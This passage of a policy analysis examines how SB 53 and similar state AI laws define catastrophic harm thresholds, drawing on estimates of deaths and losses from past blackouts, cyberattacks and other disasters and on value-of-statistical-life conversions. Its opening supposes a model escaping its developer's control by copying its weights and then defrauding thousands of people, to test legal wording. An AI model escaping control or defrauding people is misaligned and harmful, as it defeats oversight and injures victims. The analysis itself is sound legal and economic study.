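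SB 53 also does not require that the damaged property belong to someone outside the AI company. Suppose a developer's model weights are worth $2 billion, and the model escapes by copying them to an outside server. If losing exclusive control of the weights counts as damage to property, the escape could meet the damage threshold without harming anyone else. The Act's whistleblower section counts a theft of weights as a critical safety incident if it causes any property loss, but the developer's duty to report a theft applies only if it causes death or bodily injury.

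### Forty thousand small frauds

If a model acting alone cheated 40,000 people out of $30,000 each over 60 days, the losses would total $1.2 billion but average only $20 million a day. SB 53 would cover the frauds only if they all arose from "a single incident", a phrase it does not define.

One way to count incidents is by cause. If the model escaped its developer's control and then committed the frauds, the escape is a single incident on the Act's list, and the whole $1.2 billion arises from it. Counting by effect gives 40,000 incidents, one for each victim.

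Courts have faced the same choice in insurance cases. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the leaseholder of the World Trade Center and its insurers went to court over whether the two hijacked planes counted as one "occurrence" or two. Juries decided differently for different insurers, largely because the policies were worded differently.

California's drafting history favors counting the frauds separately. As Senator Scott Wiener introduced it, SB 1047, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), measured cyberattack damage across "a single incident or multiple related incidents". The final version referred to a "series of cyberattacks", and Zvi Mowshowitz's *Guide to SB 1047* summarised the damage measure as covering related incidents. Since legislators cut "scheme, or course of conduct" from SB 53's July draft,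 a court would probably infer that they no longer wanted to count related crimes together.

On the most likely reading, losses from the frauds are combined only if the frauds follow from one identifiable event, such as an escape. If a company instead used the model as an unsupervised sales agent and never noticed that it had begun to cheat customers, the victims would lose the same $1.2 billion, but their losses might never be combined. The first RAISE Act did not require a single event. It covered harm from a developer's "use, storage, or release" of a model, so all the frauds could have counted in both cases.

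The requirement is easier to apply to epidemics. If an attacker releases a pathogen once, infections may spread across many countries for a year, but every death still results from that release.

### Where the harm falls, and who adds it up

SB 53 does not require the victims or the property to be in California. According to the New York State Senate, the amended RAISE Act applies to models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York, wherever the harm occurs. SB 1047's clause on cyberattacks covered only infrastructure whose failure would have a debilitating effect within California. A model's attack on the Spanish power grid could therefore count under SB 53 but would have fallen outside that clause.

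The statutes do not set a date for converting foreign losses into dollars. An attack that destroyed €900 million of property would fall short of $1 billion at $1.08 to the euro ($972 million) but exceed it at $1.15 ($1.035 billion). The lack of an inflation adjustment can likewise change whether the same damage meets the threshold.

Before an incident, the developer estimates the potential harm using a method it chooses. SB 53 bans misleading statements about catastrophic risk but exempts those that were reasonable and made in good faith. A developer that excluded lost output from its estimates could probably rely on that exemption, since that would be a reasonable reading of "property".

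New York and Illinois require developers to report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of learning facts that support a reasonable belief that one has occurred, while California allows 15 days. If nobody has been hurt in the three-day blackout, the duty to report may depend on whether losses exceed $1 billion. The developer has no access to the accounts of the power company or the factories, so it could honestly take weeks to form a reasonable belief that losses are that high. This is another reason to base reporting duties on what a model did instead of the size of the loss.

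New York may be the first state to settle some of these questions. Wiley Rein's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), another law firm's briefing, explains that a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services can write regulations to implement the law, including extra reporting requirements. SB 53 gives California's Office of Emergency Services a narrower power, to designate federal reporting rules that companies may follow instead of the state's. Only California's Attorney General can sue for penalties under SB 53, so a California court may not interpret "serious injury" or "single incident" until the Attorney General brings a case that depends on those terms.

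## How uncertain damage and death estimates are

Even if courts settled the meaning of every word in SB 53, someone would still have to estimate the harm, and past disasters show how hard that is. Two counts of the deaths one blackout caused in New York City differ by a factor of 15, and two estimates of what another blackout cost Texas differ by a factor of 30. Several well-known events exceed the threshold of 50 people or $1 billion on one reasonable estimate and fall below it on another. AI did not cause any of these events, so this section compares only their size with the threshold.

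### Deaths that no certificate records

On 14 August 2003, a blackout cut power to more than 50 million people in the northeastern United States and Ontario. EBSCO's *Northeastern blackout of 2003*, an encyclopedia article, puts the death toll at eleven. New York City's health department attributed six deaths in the city to the blackout, most of them from carbon monoxide poisoning, according to Cyprus Mail's *Spike in deaths blamed on 2003 New York blackout*.

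Anderson and Bell's *Lights Out* estimates the toll in New York City alone at about 90. They modeled the city's daily deaths from 1987 to 2005, allowing for weather, the day of the week, the season and long-term trends. They then compared the number of people who would ordinarily have died on two such August days with the number who did. Accidental deaths more than doubled, but they accounted for only 12 of the excess deaths because accidents kill few people on a normal day. Heart and circulatory conditions accounted for another 38, respiratory problems for 3 and other illnesses for 37, the Cyprus Mail reported.

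No doctor could know whether a particular heart patient would have lived if the elevators had been running. The excess-death method doesn't require an answer, but it cannot show which deaths were among the 90. It also works only when the extra deaths exceed ordinary variation. The 90 deaths were a 28% increase, so about 320 people would normally have died in that time (90 ÷ 0.28). In 19 cases out of 20, chance alone would move that count by no more than about 35 in either direction (1.96 × √320), so it is unlikely to explain an excess of 90.

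On 28 April 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost power for about ten hours, and officials reported eight deaths. *Exploring all-cause mortality surveillance during the Iberian Peninsula power outage* (García-García, León-Gómez and colleagues, 2025) estimated 147 excess deaths in Spain over three days, with a margin of error from 35 fewer deaths than normal to 330 more. The estimate was a rise of 4.2%, so about 3,500 people would normally have died in that time. By the same calculation, chance could move that count by about 116 either way. If a blackout killed 51 people through heart attacks and missed treatment, the deaths would probably be visible in New York's figures but not in Spain's.

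A later study, *Excess mortality attributable to the 2025 Iberian Peninsula blackout* (Konstantinoudis and Riou, 2026), estimated 167 excess deaths in Spain over the same three days. Its range, 28 to 300, was narrower than the earlier one but still wide. It found no clear effect in Portugal. The study trained three models on deaths from 2010 to 2024, broken down by region, age and sex, and kept the one that best reproduced the daily pattern.

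Over a full week, the Spanish estimate fell to 72 extra deaths, with a range from 202 fewer than normal to 319 more. Some very frail people may have died a few days early, so that fewer died later in the week, or the extra days may have added more noise than information. Lawyers usually treat hastening a death as causing it, so deaths brought forward by four days could still count towards a legal threshold, even though they wouldn't show up in a weekly total. In New York, Anderson and Bell found that mortality stayed slightly high for the rest of August, so those deaths had not simply come a few days early.

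The death toll of the Texas power failure of February 2021 is no more certain, but the event is easier to classify because even the lowest count is more than twice SB 53's threshold of 50 deaths. The Texas Tribune (2021) reported that the state's count was at least 111 in late March. It rose to 151 by May, 210 by July and a final 246, according to Svitek (2022). Epidemiologists at the state health department compiled the state's count from disaster forms, death certificates and informal reports that they checked. BuzzFeed News (2021) instead compared deaths from causes other than COVID-19 with the number expected, and estimated 702 excess deaths in one week, with a range from 426 to 978. KUT (2022), an Austin radio station, reported that Ariel Karlinsky, a statistician who had advised on that analysis, later raised the estimate to 814 but called the new figure "very, very preliminary".

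But it is hard to tell how many of these people died because of the power failure and how many because of the cold. Car crashes made up 9% of the official toll. BuzzFeed's best evidence on this point, quoted by KUT (2021), is that neighboring states that had the storm without widespread outages showed no spike in deaths. *Winter Storm Uri, Mortality, and Health Care Use of Nursing Home Residents*, a 2025 study, compared 231 Texas nursing homes that lost power or water with 943 that did not. Residents of the homes that lost service had a slightly higher death rate, but the gap appeared in weeks 3 to 5, too late to be included in a one-week count. If someone attacked a power grid during a cold spell, investigators would also have to separate the effects of the outage from those of the cold before they could say how many deaths the attack had caused.

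Serious injuries, which SB 53 also counts, are even harder to estimate. The NYC Health Department's *How power outages affect health* reports that hospital admissions for respiratory problems in New York rose above predicted levels in 2003. That rise is useful evidence of harm, but an official can't tell from it how many patients were seriously hurt.

### What a blackout costs

Most estimates of the 2003 blackout's cost are closer together than the death counts. *The Economic Impacts of the August 2003 Blackout* (2004), a paper from ELCON, a group representing large users of electricity, collected several of them. The consultancy ICF estimated $7 billion to $10 billion by taking the cost of each unit of lost power from studies of New York's 1977 blackout and adding knock-on effects. It described the underlying idea as what customers would pay to avoid an outage. Anderson Economic Group, another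 consultancy, estimated $4.5 billion to $8.2 billion by adding up lost income, spoiled goods and the costs to utilities and governments. The Department of Energy estimated about $6 billion. The joint US–Canadian task force on the blackout put US losses at $4 billion to $10 billion, according to Kiesling.

A survey by the Ohio Manufacturers' Association gives some support for totals of this size. The association asked its members about their losses and estimated that 12,300 manufacturers had lost nearly $88,000 each, or $1.08 billion in total, in one sector of one state.

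David Wyss, an economist at Standard & Poor's, nevertheless thought the overall impact was "pretty small" (Johnson and Lefebvre, 2003, *US: Impact of Northeast blackout continues to emerge*). He was thinking about the national economy, and a loss of $6 billion was only about 0.05% of US output that year. A disaster can pass a billion-dollar threshold without showing up in national growth figures.

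All of these totals exceed $1 billion, but most of the money was lost income. In Anderson Economic Group's estimate, lost income accounted for $4.2 billion of a midpoint of $6.4 billion, while lost or spoiled goods came to between $380 million and $940 million. A court that excluded lost output from "property" would start with the spoiled goods, then have to determine how much of the utilities' $1 billion to $2 billion in costs was for damaged equipment. Inflation complicates this further, because with prices 60% higher, the same spoilage would cost about $610 million to $1.5 billion.

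The estimates for Texas differ much more because they measure different things. *Cost of Texas' 2021 deep freeze justifies weatherization*, by Golding, Kumar and Mertens, estimates the value of lost load, meaning the value of what customers would have done with the missing electricity. It uses $6,733 per megawatt-hour for firms, calculated by dividing their output by their electricity use, and $117.60 for households. The grid was short by about 14,000 megawatts for 70.5 hours, or 987,000 megawatt-hours, and the paper puts the cost at $4.3 billion. That is about $4,360 per megawatt-hour, which would be the average if roughly 64% of the missing power had been meant for firms. The method leaves out the widespread physical damage to homes and businesses.

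Insured losses, estimated at $10 billion to $20 billion, include some of that damage. The economists also cited early estimates of $80 billion to $130 billion in total losses, which they warned were very uncertain. Within days of the storm, disaster modeler Chuck Watson had suggested as much as $90 billion, according to Insurance Journal's *Most of Texas Deep Freeze $90 Billion in Losses Avoidable, Modeler Says* (2021). The Perryman Group's *Preliminary Estimates of Economic Costs of the February 2021 Texas Winter Storm* (2021) reported $86 billion to $129 billion in lost output over time. It started from early estimates of property damage and used multipliers to add the business that other firms would lose as a result.

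The consultancy also reported $197 billion to $296 billion in lost "total expenditures", which a reader could mistake for the cost of the storm. This total counts the same goods several times on their way to a customer. If a baker buys $1 of flour and sells the bread for $3, expenditures are $4, but the economy has produced only $3 of bread.

Early estimates can also lose their caveats as people repeat them. *Winter Storm Uri 2021* (Donald, 2021), an October 2021 article for the state comptroller's office, correctly attributed the range of $80 billion to $130 billion to sources that the Dallas Federal Reserve had cited. A press release from the office that month (Texas Comptroller, 2021) simply stated that the storm had resulted in losses of that size. The range was a first guess from eight months earlier, and apparently no one had measured anything new since.

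Even when every damage estimate is above $1 billion, the choice among them affects how much spending on prevention is justified. Golding and colleagues assumed that such cold comes once a decade and used their $4.3 billion estimate to argue that Texas should spend up to $430 million a year on prevention. By the same reasoning, a $100 billion loss would justify up to $10 billion a year.

### Cyber losses that keep growing

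In June 2017, Russian military intelligence released the NotPetya malware against Ukraine, and it spread to companies around the world. The drugmaker Merck reported losses of $300 million for one quarter and expected about the same for the next, while FedEx reported $300 million, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. By late 2017, the security company Cybereason had counted $1.2 billion in losses across the companies that had published figures.

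Cybereason's total was far too low, because Merck and FedEx alone lost nearly twice as much. Merck lost $1.3 billion, according to *Does Your Cyber Insurance Cover a State-Sponsored Attack?* (Bateman, 2020), and Verisk, an insurance data company, later put FedEx's loss at about $1 billion.

Estimates of insured losses moved in the same direction. Before Merck had worked out its losses, Verisk's claims unit forecast that insurers would pay $275 million for them, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Merck cyberattack could cost insurers $275M*. The unit later put insured losses from the whole attack at $3 billion and still rising, according to Asia Insurance Review. Most of those losses fell under policies that did not explicitly cover cyberattacks.

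The usual worldwide figure for NotPetya is $10 billion, which Bateman repeats and journalists have attributed to the White House. The formal White House statement, as quoted in Insurance Journal's *U.S. Says Russia to Blame for Last June's NotPetya Cyber Attack* (2018), mentioned only "billions of dollars in damage". A separate study put the losses of the victims' customers at $15 billion, with the worst losses among customers who had few other suppliers, according to MLex's *Biggest cyberattack ever caused $15 billion loss to customers*. Adding the two figures could count some harm twice, because the $10 billion may already include some of the customers' losses. All of these estimates exceed a $1 billion threshold, but an official who had to decide in the first weeks whether the attack had crossed it would have had only a few company reports to go on.

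On 19 July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike accidentally crashed computers around the world, grounding planes and closing businesses. Parametrix's *CrowdStrike to Cost Fortune 500 $5.4 billion* (2024), published five days later, estimated direct losses to the 500 largest American companies, excluding Microsoft. The average loss was $44 million, which suggests that the total comes from only about 123 affected companies ($5.4 billion ÷ $44 million). The estimate leaves out smaller and foreign firms. It also leaves out knock-on losses because it covers only lost revenue and extra expenses, as the Society of Actuaries' *CrowdStrike Disruption* explains.

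Parametrix expected insurers to cover 10% to 20% of the total, or $540 million to $1.08 billion, because many companies bear the first part of any loss themselves and have policies with low limits. CyberCube, which models cyber risk for insurers, estimated insured losses at $400 million to $1.5 billion, according to CIO Dive. The reinsurance broker Guy Carpenter also expected most of the damage to be uninsured, as Gorelick (2024) reported. These estimates fall on either side of $1 billion, and insured losses leave out most of the harm. Their advantage as a legal measure is that somebody has checked the claims.

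A cyberattack on the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover in late August 2025 stopped its British factories for about five weeks. The Cyber Monitoring Centre (2025), an independent British body that classifies cyber events, estimated the cost at £1.9 billion, or about $2.5 billion (Hallam, 2025), with a range of £1.6 billion to £2.1 billion. The estimate covers more than 5,000 British organizations but no foreign suppliers, dealers or factories. It comes from a model that used public data and industry sources, some of them anecdotal.

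In the Centre's model, the shutdown cost the carmaker £108 million a week, or £540 million (about $710 million) over five weeks. Analysts had estimated only about £50 million a week, according to Retail Systems' *Jaguar Land Rover outage estimated as 'most damaging cyber event'*, which would make the five-week loss £250 million (about $330 million). The total passes $1 billion only with the slow recovery, the repairs and other companies' losses.

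Much of the recovery was still to come when the Centre published its estimate on 22 October. The Centre assumed that production would climb in a straight line from 8 October to normal in early January. If production started near zero, the company would lose half of about 13 weeks' output during the climb, which would cost as much as £700 million (13 × £108 million ÷ 2), more than the shutdown. The Centre also assumed that the company would then run at 120% of normal for three months. At the old rate of about 5,000 cars a week, the extra production would make up for some 13,000 of the 25,000 cars lost in the shutdown, though the Centre did not consider it a major influence on its total.

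More recent estimates of cyber losses are also uncertain. For a decade, the German industry association Bitkom published a single figure for annual losses from data theft, espionage and sabotage, but in 2026 it gave a range of €211 billion to €270.8 billion. Hinton (2026), in *German Cyber Attack Losses Now Come With A Range*, attributes the change to companies that could no longer tell whether they had been attacked. The share of companies that suspected an attack but couldn't prove it rose from 10% to 29% in a year. Bitkom based the low end on companies that could demonstrate a breach, then added suspected cases above the five-year average to get the high end.

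### The anthrax letters

Weapons attacks can reverse the pattern, because doctors can identify the small number of casualties while the costs are much harder to add up. In 2001, somebody mailed at least five envelopes of anthrax spores to places on the US east coast. At least 22 people fell ill and five of them died, according to *Evaluation of the Efficacy of Methyl Bromide in the Decontamination*, a paper on fumigation. Anthrax is rare and laboratories can test for it, so doctors could identify the victims without a statistical model.

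The same paper puts the cost of environmental clean-up at about $320 million. *Effect of inoculation method on the determination of decontamination efficacy* gives more than $290 million for decontamination alone, at 23 contaminated facilities. Doubling the larger figure to allow for inflation gives $640 million. Neither figure covers the criminal investigation, medical care or disruption to the mail, which would have to add $680 million in 2001 dollars to bring the total cost of the attack to $1 billion. There is a good case for counting clean-up costs as property damage, because they pay for restoring buildings, but not for counting the cost of a police investigation.

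### Who estimates, and where

Many of the estimators had a stake in the answer. Parametrix sells cyber insurance and monitoring, and large losses help sell both. ELCON represents large electricity users, who benefit when governments take blackouts seriously. Their figures aren't necessarily wrong. ELCON's paper relied on other people's estimates, and Parametrix's range for insured losses falls entirely within CyberCube's. Victims can have reasons to estimate high or low. A company with an insurance claim wants to document every dollar of loss, but it may also want to reassure its shareholders. Some FedEx shareholders sued the company over NotPetya. AI developers have a reason to give low estimates under SB 53, because a low estimate can keep a risk out of a company's published framework.

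Poverty lowers damage estimates too. The $4.3 billion estimate for Texas depends on how much firms there produce with each megawatt-hour. In an economy that produced a fifth as much per megawatt-hour, an outage of the same size and length would cost about $860 million and fall below the threshold. Cheaper houses and equipment also lower estimates of physical damage. A count of 50 people does not change with income in this way, although the values economists place on lives often do. Since SB 53 covers harm outside California, attacks on rich countries will tend to reach its dollar threshold sooner than equally destructive attacks on poor ones.

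### Where each event falls

The table compares the lowest and highest figures for each event with 50 casualties and $1 billion. It includes some figures that cover only part of the harm, such as insured losses, because an official might rely on them. It does not determine which losses count as property losses. The two Iberian studies did not estimate losses.

| Event | Casualties | Against 50 | Losses | Against $1 billion |
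|---|---|---|---|---|
| Northeast blackout, 2003 | 11 official deaths; about 90 excess deaths in New York City | Either side | $380 million (spoiled goods) to $10 billion | Either side |
| Texas power failure, 2021 | 111 to 814 deaths | Above | $4.3 billion to $130 billion | Above |
| Iberian blackout, 2025 | 8 official deaths; 167 excess deaths in Spain | Either side | No estimate | Unknown |
| NotPetya, 2017 | No known deaths | Below | $1.2 billion to $15 billion | Above |
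| CrowdStrike outage, 2024 | No known deaths | Below | $400 million (insured) to $5.4 billion | Either side |
| Jaguar Land Rover attack, 2025 | No known deaths | Below | $330 million (shutdown only) to $2.8 billion | Either side |
| Anthrax letters, 2001 | 22, including 5 deaths | Below | $290 million to $320 million (clean-up) | Below |

The CrowdStrike outage and the NotPetya attack have no known deaths, but either could have caused deaths that went undetected. Health care had the largest losses of any industry in the CrowdStrike outage, and NotPetya forced Merck to borrow vaccines from a national stockpile. If either event killed a few dozen people worldwide by delaying treatment, those deaths would be even harder to detect than the ones in Spain.

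The problem would remain with a different dollar figure. At $5 billion, the Jaguar Land Rover attack would fall clearly below the threshold, but Texas and NotPetya, which are now clearly above it, could fall on either side depending on the estimate. A legislature could do more by specifying which estimates to use, such as deaths that a health agency attributes to the event within 90 days and direct costs without multipliers. This rule would miss most of the 2003 New York deaths, but officials applying it to the same event would be much more likely to agree.

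## Converting deaths into dollars

SB 53 does not convert deaths and property damage into a common unit. Federal agencies routinely convert deaths into dollars, using the value of a statistical life (VSL), to compare the cost of a safety rule with the deaths it would prevent. The same conversion can show whether 50 casualties and $1 billion are harms of similar size by the government's own accounting.

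### From $100 to $10 million

The US Environmental Protection Agency's guide *Mortality Risk Valuation* gives an example of how the value of a statistical life (VSL) is calculated. Suppose 100,000 people would each pay an average of $100 to cut their own risk of dying in the next year by 1 in 100,000. The group could then expect one fewer death that year (100,000 × 1/100,000). Together, its members would pay $10 million for that reduction (100,000 × $100), so the VSL is $10 million.

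A VSL of $10 million is the same as $10 per person for each one-in-a-million chance of death. Nobody in the example has offered $10 million to save a particular person or agreed to die for that sum. To avoid that misunderstanding, the agency proposed calling the measure the "value of mortality risk" and stating it in a smaller unit, the price of a one-in-a-million risk.

Economists estimate what people would pay in several ways, and the Department of Transportation's *Revised Departmental Guidance 2016* (2016) sets out the weaknesses of each. The most widely cited studies use wages. If two jobs are alike except that one carries an extra 1-in-10,000 risk of death each year and pays $1,000 more, workers who take it are accepting that risk for the extra pay, which implies a VSL of $10 million ($1,000 × 10,000). Real jobs differ in many other ways, so researchers must use statistical methods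 to isolate the part of the wage that compensates for danger. They also have to assume that workers know roughly how dangerous their jobs are.

Other studies look at what people buy. A cyclist who pays $50 for a helmet might have been willing to pay $200, so the price may understate how much they value the protection.

Surveys avoid this problem by asking people directly what they would pay to reduce a risk, and they can cover dangers that aren't reflected in market prices. But the answers are hypothetical, and they often don't rise in proportion to the risk. If people would pay $100 to remove a 1-in-100,000 risk but only $150 to remove one twice as large, the first answer gives a VSL of $10 million and the second gives $7.5 million.

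In the 1960s and 1970s, analysts instead valued a death by the victim's expected earnings. By that measure, a retired person's death cost almost nothing, and economists came to think the measure understated the loss.

### What federal agencies use now

The Department of Transportation bases its value of a statistical life on wage studies, as a panel of economists advised. The department found 15 studies that used a complete federal count of workplace deaths, rejected six and averaged the other nine, which gave $9.1 million in 2012 dollars. Two of the rejected studies had produced values of about $22 million and $36 million, which the department considered implausibly high. After adjustments for prices and incomes, the value for 2025 is $14.2 million, according to the department's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021, last updated March 2026).

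The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) uses almost the same figure. *HHS Standard Values for Regulatory Analysis, 2026* (Kearsley, 2026) sets a central value of $14.1 million for each death in 2026, with low and high values of $6.6 million and $21.5 million.

EPA's figure is lower and based on older evidence. EPA (2024) recommends $10.7 million in 2022 dollars, or about $11.8 million after adjusting for roughly 10% inflation. The figure comes from 26 estimates published between 1974 and 1991, which range from $1.3 million to $30.2 million. The agency concedes that these estimates may reflect outdated incomes and attitudes to risk.

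Agencies have also changed when they use a VSL. In January 2026, in a rule on gas turbines, EPA stopped putting a dollar value on the health benefits of reducing fine particles and ozone. According to the law firm Arnold & Porter (2026), EPA argued that its earlier estimates had implied more certainty than the evidence supported. It would still estimate how much a rule cut emissions. EPA's administrator, Lee Zeldin, wrote that the agency would "still be considering lives saved when setting pollution limits", ABC News (2026) reported.

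Hubbell and Krupnick (2026), in *How the US Environmental Protection Agency Got It Wrong About Monetizing Benefits*, reply that the agency had published ranges and tests of its assumptions for decades, and that it still gives dollar figures for companies' costs even though those are uncertain too. The second point is stronger, because leaving one side of a dollar comparison blank amounts to counting it as zero. Kip Viscusi, an economist at Vanderbilt who helped develop the government's method, called a zero value for lives saved "unprecedented", according to Newsday.

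EPA had estimated that its 2024 standard for fine particles would prevent up to 4,500 early deaths in 2032 and bring up to $46 billion in net health benefits. At $10.7 million each, 4,500 deaths come to about $48 billion, so the deaths account for nearly all of the value. The agency has not withdrawn its VSL, and its stated doubt is mainly about the models that predict how many people the pollution kills.

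In February 2026 the Consumer Product Safety Commission withdrew guidance that had told its analysts to test the effect of valuing a child's life at $26 million, twice the value for an adult. The commission said the evidence was too thin because it came from only four surveys (Federal Register, 2026). At $26 million per child, an attack on a school would reach $1 billion at 39 deaths, compared with 71 at the Transportation Department's value.

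White House guidance on such analyses also changed. According to Robinson, a researcher at Harvard, the Biden administration finished revising the 2003 version in November 2023, and the Trump administration rescinded the revision in January 2025. The 2003 version mentions values of up to $10 million in 2001 dollars, or roughly $16 million in 2023 dollars according to the commission's notice.

### The thresholds at official rates

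At a round value of $10 million per death, $1 billion equals 100 deaths and 50 deaths equal $500 million. The table repeats both conversions with the official values and with SB 53's implied exchange rate.

| Value per death | Where it comes from | Deaths equal to $1 billion | Value of 50 deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| $6.6 million | HHS, low | 152 | $330 million |
| $10 million | Round figure | 100 | $500 million |
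| $11.8 million | EPA, with inflation added | 85 | $590 million |
| $14.1 million | HHS, central | 71 | $705 million |
| $14.2 million | Department of Transportation | 70 | $710 million |
| $20 million | SB 53 ($1 billion ÷ 50) | 50 | $1 billion |
| $21.5 million | HHS, high | 47 | $1.075 billion |

At the Transportation value, California's $1 billion figure is equivalent to about 70 deaths. The July 2025 draft paired it with 100 deaths, which implied a value per death 30% below Transportation's. The enacted law pairs it with 50, which implies a value 41% above. Both values fall within the HHS range, so both are consistent with federal practice, at least for deaths.

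The two thresholds in OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework are much further apart. On the lowest reading of its wording, they are $200 billion in damage and 2,000 casualties. At $14.2 million per death, $200 billion equals about 14,000 deaths, so by this accounting an economic disaster would have to be about seven times as bad as a deadly one to meet the company's definition.

The comparison will change even if nobody amends SB 53. The Department of Transportation's value of a statistical life rose from $9.1 million for 2012 to $14.2 million for 2025, or about 3.5% a year. At that pace it will reach $20 million in about 2035, and after that the law's death threshold will represent more harm than its dollar threshold.

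By official values, the grid attack described earlier is worse than the bank theft. At $14.2 million per death, it comes to $1.468 billion ($568 million + $900 million), compared with $1.01 billion for the theft. The theft would be worse only if a death were valued below $2.75 million. Five of EPA's 26 estimates are below that value, but no agency's current range goes that low.

### Fifty serious injuries

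SB 53 counts a serious injury as much as a death, unlike federal practice. The Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration (FMCSA), which regulates trucks and buses, values injuries as fractions of the VSL. FMCSA's *Crash Cost Methodology 2025* (2025) sets these fractions using a medical scale on which "serious" is the third of six levels. The dollar figures below multiply the fractions by $14.2 million.

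| Level | Fraction of VSL | One person | 50 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | 0.047 | $0.67 million | $33 million |
| Serious | 0.105 | $1.49 million | $75 million |
| Severe | 0.266 | $3.78 million | $189 million |
| Critical | 0.593 | $8.42 million | $421 million |
| Fatal | 1 | $14.2 million | $710 million |

On this scale, 50 serious injuries are worth about $75 million, less than a thirteenth of SB 53's $1 billion damage figure. Reaching that figure would take 671 serious injuries. The nerve agent attack with nine deaths and 45 serious injuries meets the casualty measure but comes to about $195 million ($128 million for the deaths and $67 million for the injuries). A broken wrist would probably rate only as moderate, so the subway attack that broke 51 wrists comes to about $34 million.

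These amounts cover the loss of health and enjoyment of life. FMCSA adds medical bills, lost work and similar costs separately, but they are usually too small to close the gap between a serious injury and a death. A drafter who used the official fractions would have to count each serious injury as about a tenth of a death, or set a separate, much higher threshold for injuries.

The simpler rule spares developers from predicting who would survive. It also makes sense as a measure of danger, since an attack that seriously injures 50 people could easily have killed many of them. But if the rule measures danger, the exchange rate it implies is weak evidence of what legislators think an injury is worth.

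### Small risks spread over many people

Calculations using the value of a statistical life (VSL) rely on the assumption that people would pay twice as much to remove twice the risk. The Department of Transportation accepts this assumption for small risks but warns that it fails once the payment takes up a large part of a person's income, and that a constant VSL is then inappropriate.

Whether this matters for a paired threshold depends on how many people share the danger. Suppose an attack would kill 51 of California's 39 million people, and nobody knows which ones. Each person's risk of dying is about 1.3 in a million. At $14.20 for each one-in-a-million risk, the average Californian would pay about $18.60 to prevent the attack. Together they would pay $724 million, or $14.2 million for each death prevented. Most people can afford $18.60, so the method works about as well here as it does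 for a rule on car brakes.

Now suppose the same 51 deaths would occur in a town of 510 people beside a chemical plant. Each resident faces a 10% risk, and the formula gives a payment of $1.42 million per person. Few residents have that much money, so together they could pay far less than $724 million, even though the expected deaths are the same and nobody would conclude that the attack was less serious.

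Officials usually avoid the difficulty by using one national value for every death. That is a sensible policy, but it reflects a choice about how to treat people rather than what the residents would pay.

### Many deaths at once, and deaths from terrorism

Most VSL studies concern workers who die one at a time in jobs they chose. The events that SB 53 covers would kill many people at once, without their consent and often because someone intended it. If people would pay more to avoid such deaths, $14.2 million per death is too low.

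EPA lists eight features of a risk that affect how people perceive it, including whether it is voluntary, catastrophic, controllable or man-made. But EPA found no consensus on how much these features change willingness to pay, or even on whether they raise or lower it. Its scientific advisers supported adjustments only for the timing of a risk and for growth in incomes.

It is hard to settle on a number because, in surveys, people value preventing some kinds of death more than others. In the 1990s, the British economists Michael Jones-Lee and Graham Loomes asked people about safety on the London Underground. Respondents would pay about 50% more per life saved there than on the roads, but they would not pay extra per life to prevent large accidents instead of small ones. A survey that Viscusi published in 2009 found that Americans valued preventing a death from terrorism about as much as preventing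 a traffic death, and nearly twice as much as preventing a death in a natural disaster.

There is some evidence that the cause of death matters, and less that the number killed together does. The size of any premium could easily change how SB 53's thresholds for deaths and damage compare. With no premium over the Transportation value, 50 deaths are worth less than $1 billion, so the law treats casualties more strictly than damage. With a 41% premium, 50 deaths are worth $1 billion, and with a 100% premium, 36 deaths are enough to reach that amount. The research is not precise enough to choose among these premiums.

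### Poorer countries and shortened lives

Because SB 53 counts harm abroad, an analyst using a VSL would have to decide whether to vary it with income. Richer people can pay more for safety, and estimates differ greatly between countries. Studies disagree about how quickly the VSL rises with income. A review by the economist Ted Miller found that it rises roughly in proportion, while Viscusi and Joseph Aldy found that a 10% increase in income raises it by only 5% to 6%.

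In a country with a fifth of American income, the proportional rule would cut the value per death from $14.2 million to $2.84 million, so $1 billion would equal 352 deaths. With Viscusi and Aldy's slower rate, the value would be about $5.9 million, and $1 billion would equal 171 deaths. Within the United States, agencies do not adjust for income differences among the people a regulation protects. The moral case against adjusting for income between countries is a separate matter.

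Another choice is whether to value lives or years of life. HHS publishes a value per year of life, which is $611,000 at its lower discount rate. It divides its VSL by the number of years a typical 40-year-old has left, giving later years less weight. The choice matters for blackouts, which may hasten the deaths of very ill people who had few years left.

The second study of the 2025 Iberian blackout estimated 167 excess deaths in Spain. At $14.1 million per death, the loss is about $2.4 billion. If each person would otherwise have lived only four more days, valuing a year of life at $611,000 would put the loss at about $6,700 per person (4 ÷ 365 × $611,000), or $1.1 million in total. Nobody knows how much longer they would have lived, so neither total is reliable. EPA recommends against using a value per year because researchers have not established that each year of life is worth the same.

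### Catastrophes that destroy lives and income

A fixed VSL is a poor approximation for much larger disasters because the disaster itself makes people poorer. *Welfare Costs of Catastrophes* (2020), by Ian Martin and Robert Pindyck, addresses this with a model in which some catastrophes reduce everyone's consumption and others kill a share of the population. The model uses the VSL to convert deaths into an equivalent fall in consumption, so that both kinds of harm have the same unit.

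For a rough conversion, suppose a pandemic would kill 1% of people at random. With a VSL of $10 million, removing that risk is worth about $100,000 to each person. An American consumes about $56,000 a year, or $2.24 million over 40 years, so the pandemic is about as bad for each person as losing 4.5% of that consumption. In Martin and Pindyck's full model, which also includes the economic slump that would come with a pandemic, people would give up 10% or more of annual consumption to avoid major pandemics.

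Their earlier paper, *Averting Catastrophes* (2015), also explains why an analyst can't value each catastrophe separately and add up the results. Several prevention projects may each be worth their cost alone without all being worth doing together, because each project leaves people with less money for the next and preventing one disaster changes how much they stand to lose from the others.

These corrections are tiny near SB 53's threshold. A loss of $1 billion is about 0.003% of annual US output, too little to change what Americans would pay for safety. But if a catastrophe cut incomes by a fifth, a proportional fall in the VSL would take it from $14.2 million to about $11.4 million. The exchange rate used near the threshold may therefore be wrong for a disaster a thousand times as large.

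### How much to spend on AI risk

In *How much should we spend to reduce A.I.'s existential risk?* (2025), the Stanford economist Charles Jones applies the value of a statistical life (VSL) to a disaster in which AI kills everyone. He first calculates that, at $10 million per life, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each American, more than a year's output per person (about $85,000).

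That sum gives the value of removing the whole risk. How much to spend depends also on what the spending achieves, so Jones multiplies three numbers:

share spent ÷ share consumed = effectiveness × risk × value of life

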